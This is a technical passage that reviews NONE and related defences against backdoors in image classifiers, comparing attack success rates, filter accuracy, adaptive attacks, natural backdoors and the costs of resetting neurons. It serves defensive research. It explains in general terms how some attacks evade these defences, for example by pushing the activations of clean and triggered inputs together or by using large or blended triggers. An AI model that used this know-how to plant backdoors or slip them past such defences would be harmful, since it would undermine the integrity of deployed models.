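The filter's precision is the share of dropped images that carry a trigger, and its recall is the share of triggered images that it drops. This use of "precision" is unrelated to the "precise" backdoors of the hyperplane theorem. In the worked example, precision is 49/51, or 96%, and recall is 49/50, or 98%.

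On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report precision and recall between 98.80% and 100%. At the default 5% poisoning, there are 2,500 triggered images, so a recall of 98.80% would leave 30 of them in the data, and a precision of 98.80% would mean removing about 30 clean images by mistake. Losing 30 of 47,500 clean images is harmless, but the 30 remaining triggered images matter more, since around 50 were enough for Chen and colleagues' face-recognition attack. NONE has some protection against them because it trains the reset neurons for only a few epochs at a low learning rate, which leaves little time to relearn a rare pattern.

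These figures are better than one would expect from the published steps. Jenks natural breaks always returns two groups, even if the neuron doesn't respond to the trigger and its activations form a single bell curve. The usual form of the method weights each group by its size and would split such a curve in the middle. Group B would then be the lower half, and with λ = 3 the defender would drop every image more than about one standard deviation above the overall mean, or 16% of the clean data.

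Because the criterion printed in the paper leaves out those weights, the lowest ratio often comes from splitting off a single extreme value, which forms a group with zero variance. For 1,000 normally distributed values, such a cut gives a ratio of about 0.31, against 0.53 for a cut in the middle. This does little damage if the extreme value is at the top, but if it is at the bottom, group B contains one image, σ is zero, and the standardised values are undefined. A working implementation needs a minimum group size or something similar.

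Filtering also needs a way to combine neurons. Read literally, the procedure drops an image if its value is too high on any one flagged neuron. Wang and colleagues filter with more neurons than they reset, by default 10% of each layer. When they varied this share, clean accuracy under the single-target patch attack was still 93.05% with every neuron taking part. ResNet18 has roughly 3,900 filters in its main layers. If each independently dropped just 0.1% of the clean images, together they would drop about 98% of them. Real neurons are far from independent, but accuracy that stable suggests that the code averages across neurons or counts votes.

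Filtering cannot help against a natural backdoor, because the training data contains no triggered images. Every image that NONE drops is dropped by mistake, and any benefit has to come from resetting neurons.

### Looking at the shape of the distribution

A neuron that responds to the trigger has a mixture of two kinds of pre-activation, whether or not it is usually on. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, built two selection rules on this. They define a backdoor neuron by its effect: removing it must noticeably reduce the network's error on triggered images, measured against their true labels. Their assumption about pre-activations is that each neuron follows

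(1 − ρ) · N(μ, σ²) + ρ · N(μ̂, σ̂²),

with one bell curve for clean images and one for triggered images. In an ordinary neuron, the two curves have nearly the same mean and variance. In a backdoor neuron, the means are clearly different. For a convolutional filter, they take the largest value in the grid as the pre-activation.

Their entropy rule, like NONE, is for defenders who have the poisoned training set. Differential entropy, −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz, measures how spread out a distribution is. Among all distributions with a given variance, the bell curve has the highest entropy. The defender rescales each neuron's pre-activations to mean 0 and variance 1, then computes the entropy. An ordinary neuron should come close to the maximum of 1.42, and a mixture of two separate curves must fall below it.

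This rule differs so much from P(A ≥ 0) because it subtracts the mean. A trigger detector that is off for 95% of images gets the same entropy as one that is always on, as long as the two curves are equally far apart in both cases. However, the entropy depends on the poisoning rate. For curves ten standard deviations apart, it is 0.74 at 5% poisoning and 1.25 at 0.5%, and the second value is much closer to an ordinary neuron's.

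Zheng and colleagues remove a neuron if its entropy is more than u standard deviations below the average for its layer, with u = 3 on CIFAR-10. The number of neurons removed therefore depends on the data and can be zero, whereas NONE resets 3% of every layer even in a clean network. With u = 3, the rule can never remove more than a tenth of a layer, because at most 1/(1 + u²) of any set of numbers can lie u standard deviations below its mean (Cantelli's inequality). If an attack spread across a quarter of the neurons, their low scores would lower the average and widen the standard deviation, and most of them would not be removed.

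The other rule is for defenders with a finished model and some clean images. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values during training and stores a running mean and variance for later use. If some training images carried a trigger, they influenced the stored values. The defender computes the mean μ_s and variance σ_s² on clean images and compares them with the stored μ_b and σ_b²:

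D = log(σ_b/σ_s) + (σ_s² + (μ_s − μ_b)²) / (2σ_b²) − ½.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two bell curves, which is zero when they match. The defender removes neurons whose values are unusually large for their layer.

The rules behave very differently on four invented neurons. Suppose 1,000 images include 100 real airplanes and 50 patched images of other things, mislabelled "airplane". The network assigns a high airplane probability to these 150 images and a low one to the other 850. Each neuron that distinguishes between images has a low and a high activation level, five units apart, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each.

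| Neuron | P(A ≥ 0) | Confidence gap | Entropy | Batch-norm mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On only for the trigger | 0.05 | 1.67 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Always on, higher for the trigger | 0.98 | 1.67 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Always on, same for the trigger | 0.98 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 |
| On only for real airplanes | 0.10 | 3.33 | 0.59 | 0.00 |

P(A ≥ 0) does not distinguish between the two always-on neurons and ranks the pure trigger detector last. The confidence gap and the entropy both flag the trigger neurons, but they rank the airplane detector as more suspicious. Only the batch-norm mismatch, which requires a set of clean images, separates both trigger neurons from the other two, because airplanes are about as common in clean data as in the training set and triggers are not.

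The airplane detector does not follow the single bell curve assumed for ordinary neurons. Real networks may contain few neurons that are so sharply divided, and the test results suggest that such neurons are not a serious problem for the entropy rule. Zheng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, then removed the selected neurons without further training.

| Attack | ASR, undefended | ASR, entropy rule | ASR, batch-norm rule |
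| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets, one target | 100.00% | 0.86% | 1.60% |
| BadNets, label-specific | 93.89% | 0.61% | 0.72% |
| Label-consistent | 98.83% | 0.91% | 7.03% |
| WaNet | 99.67% | 2.80% | 3.39% |
| Blend | 99.62% | 2.24% | 2.71% |
| Refool | 98.40% | 8.90% | 6.48% |
| Input-aware | 97.91% | 0.94% | 0.64% |

Refool uses a faint reflection as the trigger, and the input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image. Neither rule cost more than 0.89 points of clean accuracy in any of these tests, so neither can have removed many neurons that the network needed. (The paper describes ASR as below 1% with both rules in its discussion of the label-consistent and label-specific attacks, which is wrong for the batch-norm rule at 7.03%.)

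The batch-norm rule used 500 clean images in these tests, but ten were enough against BadNets, Blend and the label-consistent attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, both rules again brought ASR below 2% for every attack except Refool, whose ASR was 17.07% with the entropy rule and 23.79% with the batch-norm rule. Zheng and colleagues suspect this is because clean and reflected images produce curves that are closer together.

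These results are good evidence that many ordinary backdoors each depend on a small number of neurons. They are more direct evidence than the activation plots for NONE, because the only intervention here was removing neurons. They also cover attacks that leave no flat region in pixel space. But the 10% poisoning rate is twice NONE's default and strengthens the entropy signal, so the results don't show how well the rule would work against 250 poisoned images in 50,000.

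### Neurons that respond to both clean and triggered images

All of these methods rely on neurons responding differently to clean and triggered images. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, found that this difference can depend on how the network was trained. They tested fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and had previously worked against a sunglasses trigger in a face-recognition network. When they trained the same backdoor again with different settings, such as the learning rate, batch size, initial weights and optimiser, they found networks in which clean images also activated the backdoor neurons. For the sunglasses attack in their main comparison, fine-pruning reduced ASR only from 99.98% to 95.97%.

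Fine-pruning failed against eight of nine attacks, even though the standard for success was generous, an attack success rate (ASR) below 20%. In one of the eight, the backdoor required both a yellow triangle and a red square, and ASR stayed at 99.62%. Such a trigger is also a problem in principle for any method that scores neurons one at a time, because the network can detect the two shapes separately and combine them in a later layer.

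How much this matters for NONE depends on how the activations overlap. If a neuron is active for clean images but clearly more active for triggered ones, as in the 1,000-image example, fine-pruning will keep it, but the Jenks split and the entropy rule can still find it. If the two sets of activations coincide, filtering can't work, and a reset destroys ordinary features along with any part of the backdoor. Veldanda and Garg compared average activations in the last pooling layer, which show whether a neuron is active for both kinds of image but not whether the two distributions are separate. Their result is therefore a strong objection to fine-pruning but a weaker one to NONE.

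The attacker in their study also trained the network and could search for settings that produced the overlap. Someone who only poisons data can't do this, because the defender picks the learning rate and optimiser. A defender could still choose an unfavourable setting by accident, so it is worth plotting the flagged neurons' activations before resetting them. If the histograms don't show two groups, the split in step 4 is probably arbitrary.

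An attacker who does control training can create the overlap on purpose. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the training loss,

α · Σ (I_i(x) − I_i(x̃))²,

where I_i(x) and I_i(x̃) are the features in layer i for a clean image and its triggered version, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the two sets of features together while the network still has to give them different labels. NONE then left most of the backdoor in place, with an ASR of 94.92% at the largest α they tried.

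## How far attack success falls, and which attacks survive

NONE did much better against attackers who could only poison the training data. Wang and colleagues ran 28 tests with planted backdoors, each combining one attack, one dataset and one network. Twelve used the single-target patch attack, twelve the label-specific version, three the label-consistent attack, and one a hidden-trigger attack, in which the trigger never appears in the training images. The datasets were CIFAR-10, MNIST, GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and small subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The networks were ResNet18, NiN, two versions of VGG and, for the hidden trigger, AlexNet. The default poisoning rate was 5%.

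Without a defence, the mean attack success rate (ASR) was 93.34%. NONE cut it to 1.91%, compared with 30.32% for DP-SGD, 34.08% for NAD, 45.45% for activation clustering and 68.60% for ABL. In the twelve single-target patch tests, the ASR with NONE ranged from 0.06% to 4.91%.

The paper's abstract gives the improvement as "54.83 times lower", but 93.34% divided by 1.91% is about 49. The discrepancy matters less than it seems, because a mean of 1.70% instead of 1.91% would produce it. When the smaller number is close to zero, a slight change in it changes the ratio a lot, so the percentages are a better guide.

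Two of the rival defences are also hard to judge from the averages. DP-SGD comes second, but its clean accuracy in the single-target tests on ImageNet-10 was only 18% to 40%, too low for those networks to be useful. ABL comes last mainly because it failed against label-specific attacks and on most of the NiN and VGG networks. With ResNet18 and the single-target patch, ABL left attack success between 0.04% and 6.83% on the four datasets, and NONE left it between 0.08% and 1.07%. Wang and colleagues ran ABL with its published default settings, and they suspect that weaker networks learn the trigger too slowly for ABL to detect it. On a ResNet, the gap between NONE and ABL would probably be much smaller than the gap between their averages of 1.91% and 68.60%.

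NONE also remained effective when the attack changed moderately. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, it reduced ASR to 2.52% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and to between 1.04% and 1.39% at rates from 5% to 20%. When the trigger was a watermark spread over the picture, ASR was 5.99%. On a larger ImageNet subset, with 200 classes and 100,000 training images, ASR fell from 99.65% to 1.98%. These figures have no error bars, so it is unclear how much they would vary with a different random start.

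### An independent rerun

Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, reran NONE as one of four defences to compare with their own, PIPD. Their main tests also used CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, except for attacks that leave labels unchanged. Five of the attacks appear in both papers. The last two columns give Chen, Wu and Zhou's measurements, where available, of how well NONE's filter worked in the rerun.

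| Attack | ASR with NONE, original tests | ASR with NONE, rerun | Triggered images dropped | Clean images dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 1.07% | 1.97% | 99.80% | 18.75% |
| Label-consistent | 2.14% | 6.33% | 99.90% | 0.11% |
| SIG | 1.08% | 47.46% | 21.08% | 36.38% |
| WaNet | 0.69% | 94.86% | – | – |
| Blend | 0.93% | 99.57% | 78.84% | 33.28% |
| Input-aware | – | 9.43% | 99.84% | 0.01% |
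| A-Patch | – | 21.23% | – | – |
| Trojan | – | 24.93% | 100.00% | 0.74% |
| Refool | – | 64.27% | 79.92% | 34.07% |

(The attack called Trojan here uses a patch designed to excite particular neurons strongly.)

NONE's mean attack success rate over the nine attacks was 41.11%, the highest of the five defences. The others ranged from 0.43% for PIPD to 3.51% for DBD. ABL, which came last in the original comparison, had a mean rate of only 2.70%.

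The two papers roughly agree on BadNets and the label-consistent attack, which both use patches, but disagree completely on Blend and WaNet. The filter's misses explain much of the Blend result. If 2,500 of 50,000 images carry the trigger, the filter catches 78.84% of them, leaving 529, and also discards about 15,800 clean images. About 1.6% of the remaining images are then poisoned, three times the 0.5% at which the patch attack reached a 100% ASR on an undefended network.

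For the Trojan attack, the filter was almost perfect, but ASR was still 24.93%. Since almost no triggered images were left to learn from, the backdoor must have survived in the weights. This supports Chen, Wu and Zhou's suspicion that the neurons NONE resets are not necessarily the ones that carry the backdoor. They also infer from NONE's high clean accuracy that it drops too few images, but their own figures for Blend seem inconsistent with that.

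Even for BadNets, where the ASRs agree, the filtering results differ between the original paper and the rerun. The original paper reports that 99.84% of the images dropped in this setting carried the trigger. In the rerun, dropping 18.75% of the clean images would mean that only about 22% of the dropped images carried it.

It is hard to say which set of numbers is more accurate, because each paper proposes a defence and reports that its own does better. Chen, Wu and Zhou offer one possible reason for such differences. Some published code adds triggers to each batch during training instead of storing one fixed poisoned dataset, so an image can be clean in one epoch and triggered in another. They warn that this can heavily affect defences that filter images. They used a fixed dataset, which is also what a defender would get from a real attacker, but they don't say which earlier papers did otherwise.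 Differences in trigger strength or in NONE's settings could also matter.

In their tests on 30 ImageNet classes, NONE left attack success at 0.45% for BadNets, 0.00% for a Trojan watermark and 8.53% for Blend, so it can work against a blended trigger. For SIG, attack success was 49.57% with NONE, higher than the 43.53% without any defence.

On this evidence, NONE's results are fairly reliable for small patches but not for blended, wave-like or warped triggers. Anyone worried about those attacks should test NONE on their own data before relying on it.

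More recent comparisons don't resolve the disagreement. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) tested ABL, DBD and three newer training-time defences over five random trials, but it did not test NONE. Each defence failed against at least one attack, and ABL's ASR varied widely between trials. This variation makes single-run figures for any method in this family less convincing.

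### Large patches

Patch size was the only setting that defeated the NONE defence in the original paper's data-poisoning tests. The shares below are out of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

| Patch | Share of the picture | ASR, undefended | ASR, NONE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3×3 | 0.9% | 100.00% | 1.07% |
| 5×5 | 2.4% | 100.00% | 1.34% |
| 7×7 | 4.8% | 99.98% | 1.53% |
| 9×9 | 7.9% | 100.00% | 5.18% |
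| 15×15 | 22.0% | 100.00% | 32.27% |
| 20×20 | 39.1% | 100.00% | 99.82% |

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a large trigger is obvious and easy to learn. But an undefended network learns the 3×3 patch just as thoroughly, and a more obvious trigger should, if anything, be easier for a filter to find. The number of altered pixels can't be the whole explanation, since the NONE defence removed a Blend trigger that changes every pixel in their tests.

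The theorem doesn't explain why NONE fails on a 20×20 patch. The patch fixes 1,200 of the image's 3,072 values, and the images that carry it form a flat set just as they do for a 3×3 patch, so this case fits the theory perfectly. The original paper also reports success on WaNet and Blend, which don't fit the theory.

A more likely explanation is that a large patch has enough edges and colours of its own to occupy many of the network's filters, as a new kind of object would, so resetting 3% of each layer would leave most of the backdoor in place. Wang and colleagues chose 3% in tests with the 3×3 patch, where resetting more neurons brought no further benefit. Repeating those tests with a 15×15 patch would show whether a higher percentage helps. They also don't report how many triggered images the defence's filter catches at the larger sizes, so the attack may instead survive because the filter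 misses too many of them.

They argue that such triggers are impractical because an administrator would notice them. That is reasonable for training data that someone inspects, though less so for a dataset that nobody looks at. Even at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 1,000 images would contain about five with a patch covering at least a fifth of the picture.

### An attacker who controls training

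In tests on VGG16 with watermark triggers, NONE left an attack success rate (ASR) of 5.36% when the attacker only poisoned the data. When the attacker trained the network and pushed the activations of clean and triggered inputs together, NONE left an ASR of between 67.89% and 94.92%, depending on how strongly the attacker did so.

Surprisingly, the weakest version of the attack still had a 67.89% success rate after NONE was applied, despite being 1,000 times weaker than the strongest. Either a slight push is enough to make NONE less effective, or something else about the setup is responsible. In these tests, the attacker fine-tuned a clean network on poisoned data, whereas in the main tests the network learned both tasks together. A run with the same fine-tuning and no push would have distinguished between the two explanations, but the published results don't include one.

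Wang and colleagues reply that this attacker lies outside their threat model, in which the defender controls training and the attacker can only alter data. That is a fair answer for a company that trains its own models from scratch, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to apply NONE to a network that someone else trained, even if they have the poisoned data.

The boundary is also less firm than the reply implies. A-Patch, which dates from 2023, comes close to being an adaptive attack for someone limited to poisoning data, and according to the reply no such attack existed. The attacker adds the trigger to some extra images but keeps their correct labels, so the network can't treat the trigger alone as proof of the target class, and its internal representations of clean and triggered images become more similar. Chen, Wu and Zhou measured an ASR of 21.23% for this attack after NONE, which is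 far below 94.92% but about ten times the figure for an ordinary patch in the same study.

### What remains of natural backdoors

NONE is much less effective against natural backdoors. Wang and colleagues trained networks on unpoisoned data, searched for patterns that acted as triggers, and averaged the attack success rate over triggers covering 2% to 12% of the image. TrojAI is a dataset of artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes.

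| Dataset | Network | ASR, undefended | ASR, NONE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | NiN | 87.62% | 34.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 71.88% | 37.49% |
| TrojAI | VGG11 | 72.09% | 56.68% |
| TrojAI | ResNet18 | 54.33% | 34.98% |

Mean attack success falls from 71.48% to 40.84%, a factor of 1.75. (An appendix gives 31.49% for VGG16 instead of 37.49%, and its average for the two CIFAR-10 networks, 33.07%, is consistent with neither figure.) The other defences did worse in the CIFAR-10 tests, where attack success still averaged 75% to 80%, although they were designed for planted backdoors.

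An attacker who succeeds a third of the time is still a serious problem. The averages may also include widely varying results, because a 12% trigger is bigger than the 9×9 patch at which NONE began to lose effectiveness against planted backdoors. It is also unclear from the paper whether the search for a trigger started afresh on each defended network. If the tests reused triggers found on the undefended networks, they would miss any new ones that the retraining created.

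Later work helps explain why so much attack success remains. Tao, Cheng and colleagues searched for patch triggers in 20 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), a later version of the study that found 315 natural backdoors. They found triggers that worked 88.31% of the time on average. They then trained three networks, each on a random 80% of CIFAR-10, and found that each network's trigger worked on the other two between 80.90% and 96.30% of the time. Because the networks were trained separately, the weakness must come largely from the images they shared.

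If so, resetting neurons has a limited effect, because NONE trains the reset neurons on the same photographs, which can teach them the same pattern again. Tao and colleagues found that fine-pruning, NAD and another pruning method hardly removed natural backdoors either. They had more success with model hardening, which repeatedly searches for a working trigger and trains the network to give the right label despite it. In one network, this cut the ASR of patch triggers from 94.99% to 26.93%. They did not test NONE, and their triggers differ from those in the table above, so the results don't show which method is better. The results do suggest that removing a natural backdoor requires changing what the network learns from the data as well as which neurons it uses.

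### Orthogonality and linearity

Zhang and colleagues give the most systematic account of why some attacks survive. They tested 14 attacks against 12 defences and proposed two measures to predict whether an attack survives a defence. They did not test NONE, although they cite it and the two papers share an author, Shiqing Ma. Their results therefore apply to NONE only by analogy. They also allow the attacker full control of training, so some of their attacks fall outside the setting NONE was built for.

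Their first measure, orthogonality, is the angle between what the network would learn from clean images and what it would learn from triggered ones. They take 1,024 images of each kind and compute the average gradient for each batch, which is a list of numbers saying how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. If g_clean and g_trig are the two lists, then

orthogonality = arccos( g_clean · g_trig / (‖g_clean‖ ‖g_trig‖) ).

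At 90°, a small training step on one batch doesn't change the loss on the other. Zhang and colleagues treat about 70° as effectively orthogonal in a deep network.

The theory behind this measure assumes that the network learns the backdoor first and the ordinary task afterwards. Let θ_b be the weights after the backdoor and θ_c the weights at the end. For a triggered image x, a straight-line approximation gives

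f(x, θ_c) ≈ f(x, θ_b) + ∇f(x, θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b).

Suppose a network has two weights and the gradient is (1, 0). If ordinary training changes the weights by (0, 5), the last term is zero and the backdoor is unaffected. If it changes them by (2, 5), the output on the triggered image shifts by 2. A backdoor at right angles to the ordinary task can therefore survive any amount of clean training, but a defender can remove it with little damage because few weights matter to both. The approximation is accurate only for very wide networks, and the measured angle between two gradients is a proxy for the angle in the formula.

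The other measure, linearity, applies to the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues rank the neurons in each layer by how much they contribute on triggered images and select the top 3%. They add random noise to these neurons' inputs, record how the outputs change, and fit a straight-line relationship. Linearity is the R² of this fit, the share of the variation in the outputs that the line explains, so 1 means perfectly linear.

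A high score means that these neurons rarely switch on or off under the noise. It doesn't show that all triggered images lie in one flat region. The score also depends on the amount of noise, because very small changes switch no neurons.

The table gives the scores for trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and the ASR that remained after three repairs. SEAM makes a network forget both tasks and then relearn the ordinary one from clean images. LIRA uses a second network to generate faint noise as the trigger.

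| Attack | Orthogonality | Linearity | ASR, fine-pruning | ASR, NAD | ASR, SEAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 78.79° | 0.99 | 1.51% | 0.87% | 1.45% |
| LIRA | 72.78° | 1.00 | 60.37% | 100.00% | 2.01% |
| Blend | 72.63° | 1.00 | 5.93% | 2.22% | 2.03% |
| SIG | 72.16° | 0.77 | 79.08% | 96.47% | 0.07% |
| WaNet | 65.44° | 0.82 | 1.86% | 1.31% | 1.97% |
| Colour filter | 62.41° | 0.82 | 0.58% | 2.13% | 2.34% |
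| Refool | 61.03° | 0.88 | 99.87% | 99.01% | 27.02% |
| Composite | 42.95° | 0.68 | 91.27% | 93.89% | 52.35% |

A network with no backdoor scored 42.27° and 0.47.

The composite attack has the lowest scores and survives all three repairs because its trigger combines ordinary features that the network needs anyway. Ordinary neurons detect the trigger, and removing them harms clean accuracy. Three of the four methods that Zhang and colleagues tried for finding poisoned images, including activation clustering, found none of the composite ones. NONE would probably have the same difficulty, since both its filter and its resets depend on neurons that respond differently to the trigger.

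The scores predict the outcome less well for the other attacks. WaNet and the colour filter score lower on orthogonality than SIG and LIRA, yet fine-pruning and NAD easily remove WaNet and the colour filter but fail on SIG and LIRA. NAD left LIRA's ASR at 100%, even though LIRA's scores are nearly as high as BadNets'. On GTSRB, NAD cut LIRA's ASR to 0.02%, so the outcome depends on the dataset as well as the attack.

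Label-specific attacks on a single victim class, as Zhang and colleagues define them, had low orthogonality, between 47° and 53°, but high linearity, between 0.82 and 0.99. The network has to recognise the victim class before the trigger can work, so the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task. For a patch that turned cats into frogs, attack success was still 50.12% after fine-pruning and 43.09% after NAD. For the two other pairs of classes they tried with a patch, neither defence left it above 12%.

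Another of their experiments resembles the attack on NONE by someone who controls training. The attacker kept the network's activations close to those of a clean reference network, which lowered both scores. Fine-pruning and NAD still left attack success at 6.65% or less, but activation clustering went from finding every WaNet image to finding none. This fits NONE's failure well, because NONE also has to find triggered images by their activations. Fine-pruning and NAD don't have to find them, because they use images that the defender already knows are clean.

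The large-patch failure remains unexplained, because Zhang and colleagues did not vary the size of the trigger. Their scores also don't explain the worst result in the independent rerun of NONE, where Chen, Wu and Zhou found that attack success after the defence was 99.57% for Blend and 1.97% for BadNets. Blend has a linearity of 1.00 and an orthogonality above 70°, so a defence that relies on linearity should handle it about as well as BadNets. If the rerun is right, NONE can fail even when the backdoor is linear, probably because of how it selects neurons and images.

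## What resetting costs in convergence, clean accuracy and time

Resetting neurons erases whatever they had learned, whether or not NONE picks the right ones, and the network has five epochs to recover. This loss is easiest to see on data without triggers, where every reset neuron is an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues trained nine networks on unpoisoned data, with and without NONE. The last column below gives the loss for the same network and dataset under their single-target attack, calculated from their other results.

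| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, NONE | Points lost, unpoisoned data | Points lost, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | NiN | 91.02% | 89.40% | 1.62 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 90.78% | 89.62% | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 94.83% | 93.92% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| GTSRB | NiN | 95.68% | 95.36% | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 94.67% | 94.08% | 0.59 | 0.77 |
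| GTSRB | ResNet18 | 96.89% | 96.87% | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| ImageNet-10 | NiN | 83.34% | 79.18% | 4.16 | 1.86 |
| ImageNet-10 | VGG16 | 88.84% | 83.41% | 5.43 | 1.86 |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet18 | 89.81% | 85.25% | 4.56 | 3.49 |

Accuracy on unpoisoned data falls by a mean of 2.09 points. Wang and colleagues give 2.33% in their text. They may have averaged the proportional losses instead, which gives a similar figure of 2.35%.

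They say resetting has little effect because NONE flags only a few neurons when there is no attack. But the default setting resets the top 3% of every layer whatever their scores, which is about 117 of the 3,904 filters in ResNet18's main layers. A fixed threshold would flag only a few. *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (Douglas and Yu, 2018) found that in CIFAR-10 networks, ReLU neurons in layers without skip connections were generally active on fewer than half of the inputs by the end of training, so few ordinary neurons should pass a 95% threshold.

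In the table, NONE also seems to reduce accuracy more when the training data is clean. The mean loss under attack is only 1.15 points, and in seven of the nine cases NONE produced a more accurate network from poisoned data than from clean data. Most of those differences are small enough to be chance, but VGG16 on ImageNet-10 reached 87.11% with poisoned data and 83.41% with clean data. This is probably because the filter and the resets can only remove useful images and features from clean data, whereas an attack adds harmful ones.

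ImageNet-10 probably has the largest loss because it is small. It has 9,469 training images, so five epochs in batches of 128 take only 370 steps, compared with 1,955 for CIFAR-10. The loss under attack was only 1.66 points on the ImageNet subset with 200 classes and 100,000 images, although that task is harder. For small datasets, the number of steps is therefore a better guide than the number of epochs to how long to train after a reset with NONE.

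Some attacks also lead to a larger loss of clean accuracy. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it fell by 2.15 points under WaNet, 2.01 under a watermark trigger and 2.26 under a 15×15 patch, compared with 0.48 under the 3×3 patch.

In the natural-backdoor experiment, NiN and VGG16 started from the same accuracies as in the table, 91.02% and 90.78%, but ended at 86.94% and 81.83%, losses of 4.08 and 8.95 points. Neither set of training data was poisoned, so Wang and colleagues must have used different settings or a different procedure in the two experiments. The small losses in the table therefore don't apply to the reduction in natural backdoors, which came with these much larger losses.

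None of these results has error bars, and Wang and colleagues answered "No" to the question about them on their conference's checklist. Their tables still give a rough idea of the variation. For the default attack on ResNet18, clean accuracy with NONE is 93.62% in the main results but 93.11% in the test that varies the share of neurons the filter uses, at the default of 10%. The loss for that network is therefore half a point or a whole point, depending on which figure is used. They ran each method five times to measure running time, so they probably had the data to report a spread.

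### How a reset disturbs training

Resetting a neuron changes the inputs to the next layer, so the damage can spread to neurons that the defender didn't reset. A neuron in that layer has the pre-activation z = Σ wⱼhⱼ + b, where hⱼ is the output of neuron j in the previous layer. Resetting neuron i replaces its output hᵢ with hᵢ′, which shifts z by wᵢ(hᵢ′ − hᵢ). If hᵢ is usually about 1, wᵢ is 0.8 and the reset neuron outputs about 0.1, z falls by about 0.72. A pre-activation of 0.5 would then drop to about −0.22, and the neuron would switch off.

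Researchers who reset neurons for other reasons usually set the outgoing weights wᵢ to zero as well, so that the reset neuron has no effect until training changes those weights. This leaves the network's output nearly unchanged if the neuron was almost always off, but if it was almost always on, the next layer still loses the neuron's usual contribution of 0.8. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) describes correcting for this by adding the removed neuron's estimated average contribution to the next layer's biases, so that only the variation around that average is lost.

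Wang and colleagues describe neither step. Zeroing the outgoing weights would probably work well in a backdoor defence, because those weights also carry the trigger's effect to the target label.

Batch normalisation causes a less obvious problem. After a convolution, it rescales each filter's values to mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies them by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. If the rescaled values follow a bell curve, the chance that the result is positive is Φ(β/|γ|), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The convolution's own weights don't appear in this formula. A filter passes the 95% test when β is more than 1.645 times |γ|, and if the defender resets the convolution weights but not β and γ, the fresh filter will be on just as often as the old one. (This applies to layers where nothing is added between the normalisation and the ReLU, so only to about half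 of those in ResNet18.)

The stored means and variances are also briefly wrong after a reset. By default PyTorch, the library NONE uses, keeps 90% of the old value at each training step, so after 44 steps the old statistics count for less than 1%. Testing accuracy before then would make the reset look worse than it is.

Optimisers also keep a memory of past gradients. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that this memory stays biased towards earlier tasks, so some researchers periodically clear it. With ordinary momentum of 0.9, the old gradients fade in the same 44 steps. Adam, another common optimiser, divides each step by a running estimate of gradient size over about the last 1,000 steps. If the old neuron had very small gradients, the fresh one will take steps that are far too large.

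Clearing Adam's running averages for the reset weights isn't enough. Adam corrects these averages for having started at zero, but the correction shrinks with each training step and has almost disappeared late in training. With the usual settings and a constant gradient, a weight cleared at that point moves 3.2 times as far as it should on its first step and about 6.6 times as far on its twelfth. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) solves this for newly regrown weights in language models by giving each its own step counter, which starts at zero.

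### Resetting active and dormant neurons

Most research on resetting neurons concerns plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning when its data or task changes. This research usually resets dormant neurons. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a neuron dormant if its average absolute output is at or below a small fraction of its layer's average. Dormant neurons accumulated as their agents, trained through rewards, learned to play Atari games. Removing these neurons did not affect the agents' scores, but giving them fresh incoming weights and setting their outgoing weights to zero improved the scores.

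NONE's published rule picks nearly the opposite kind of neuron. Sokar and colleagues tried a similar rule as a comparison, resetting the most active neurons in each layer, and performance collapsed. It also collapsed when they chose neurons at random. But they reset neurons every 1,000 steps, starting with 10% and gradually reducing the share to zero, while the agent's training targets kept changing. NONE appears to reset 3% once, on fixed data, so their result is more a reason to avoid repeated resets than a prediction of what a single reset would do.

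Yang (2025), in *The Lifecycle Principle*, offers a closer comparison, because the task was ordinary image classification. Yang switched off randomly chosen neurons for long periods and then revived them, with either random weights or their old ones. ResNet-18 reached 93.43% on CIFAR-10 without any of this, 93.14% with random weights and 94.19% with the old weights. Yang describes revival with random weights as a destructive shock, but the loss of 0.29 points is within the error bars, and on a small vision transformer the random weights did slightly better than the old ones. This suggests that a network can absorb random resets of ordinary neurons fairly cheaply, at least in the fully connected layers that Yang's method covers. (A defender couldn't restore the old weights anyway, since that would bring the backdoor back.)

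Plasticity researchers also study neurons that are almost always on. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, call them linearised, or "zombie units". These neurons still pass gradients along, but too many of them reduce the range of functions the network can represent. The number of linearised neurons spiked when Lyle and colleagues abruptly changed the labels a network had to learn, even though there was no attacker. A defender who flags always-on neurons may therefore find many of them in a clean network, especially after a sudden change in its training data.

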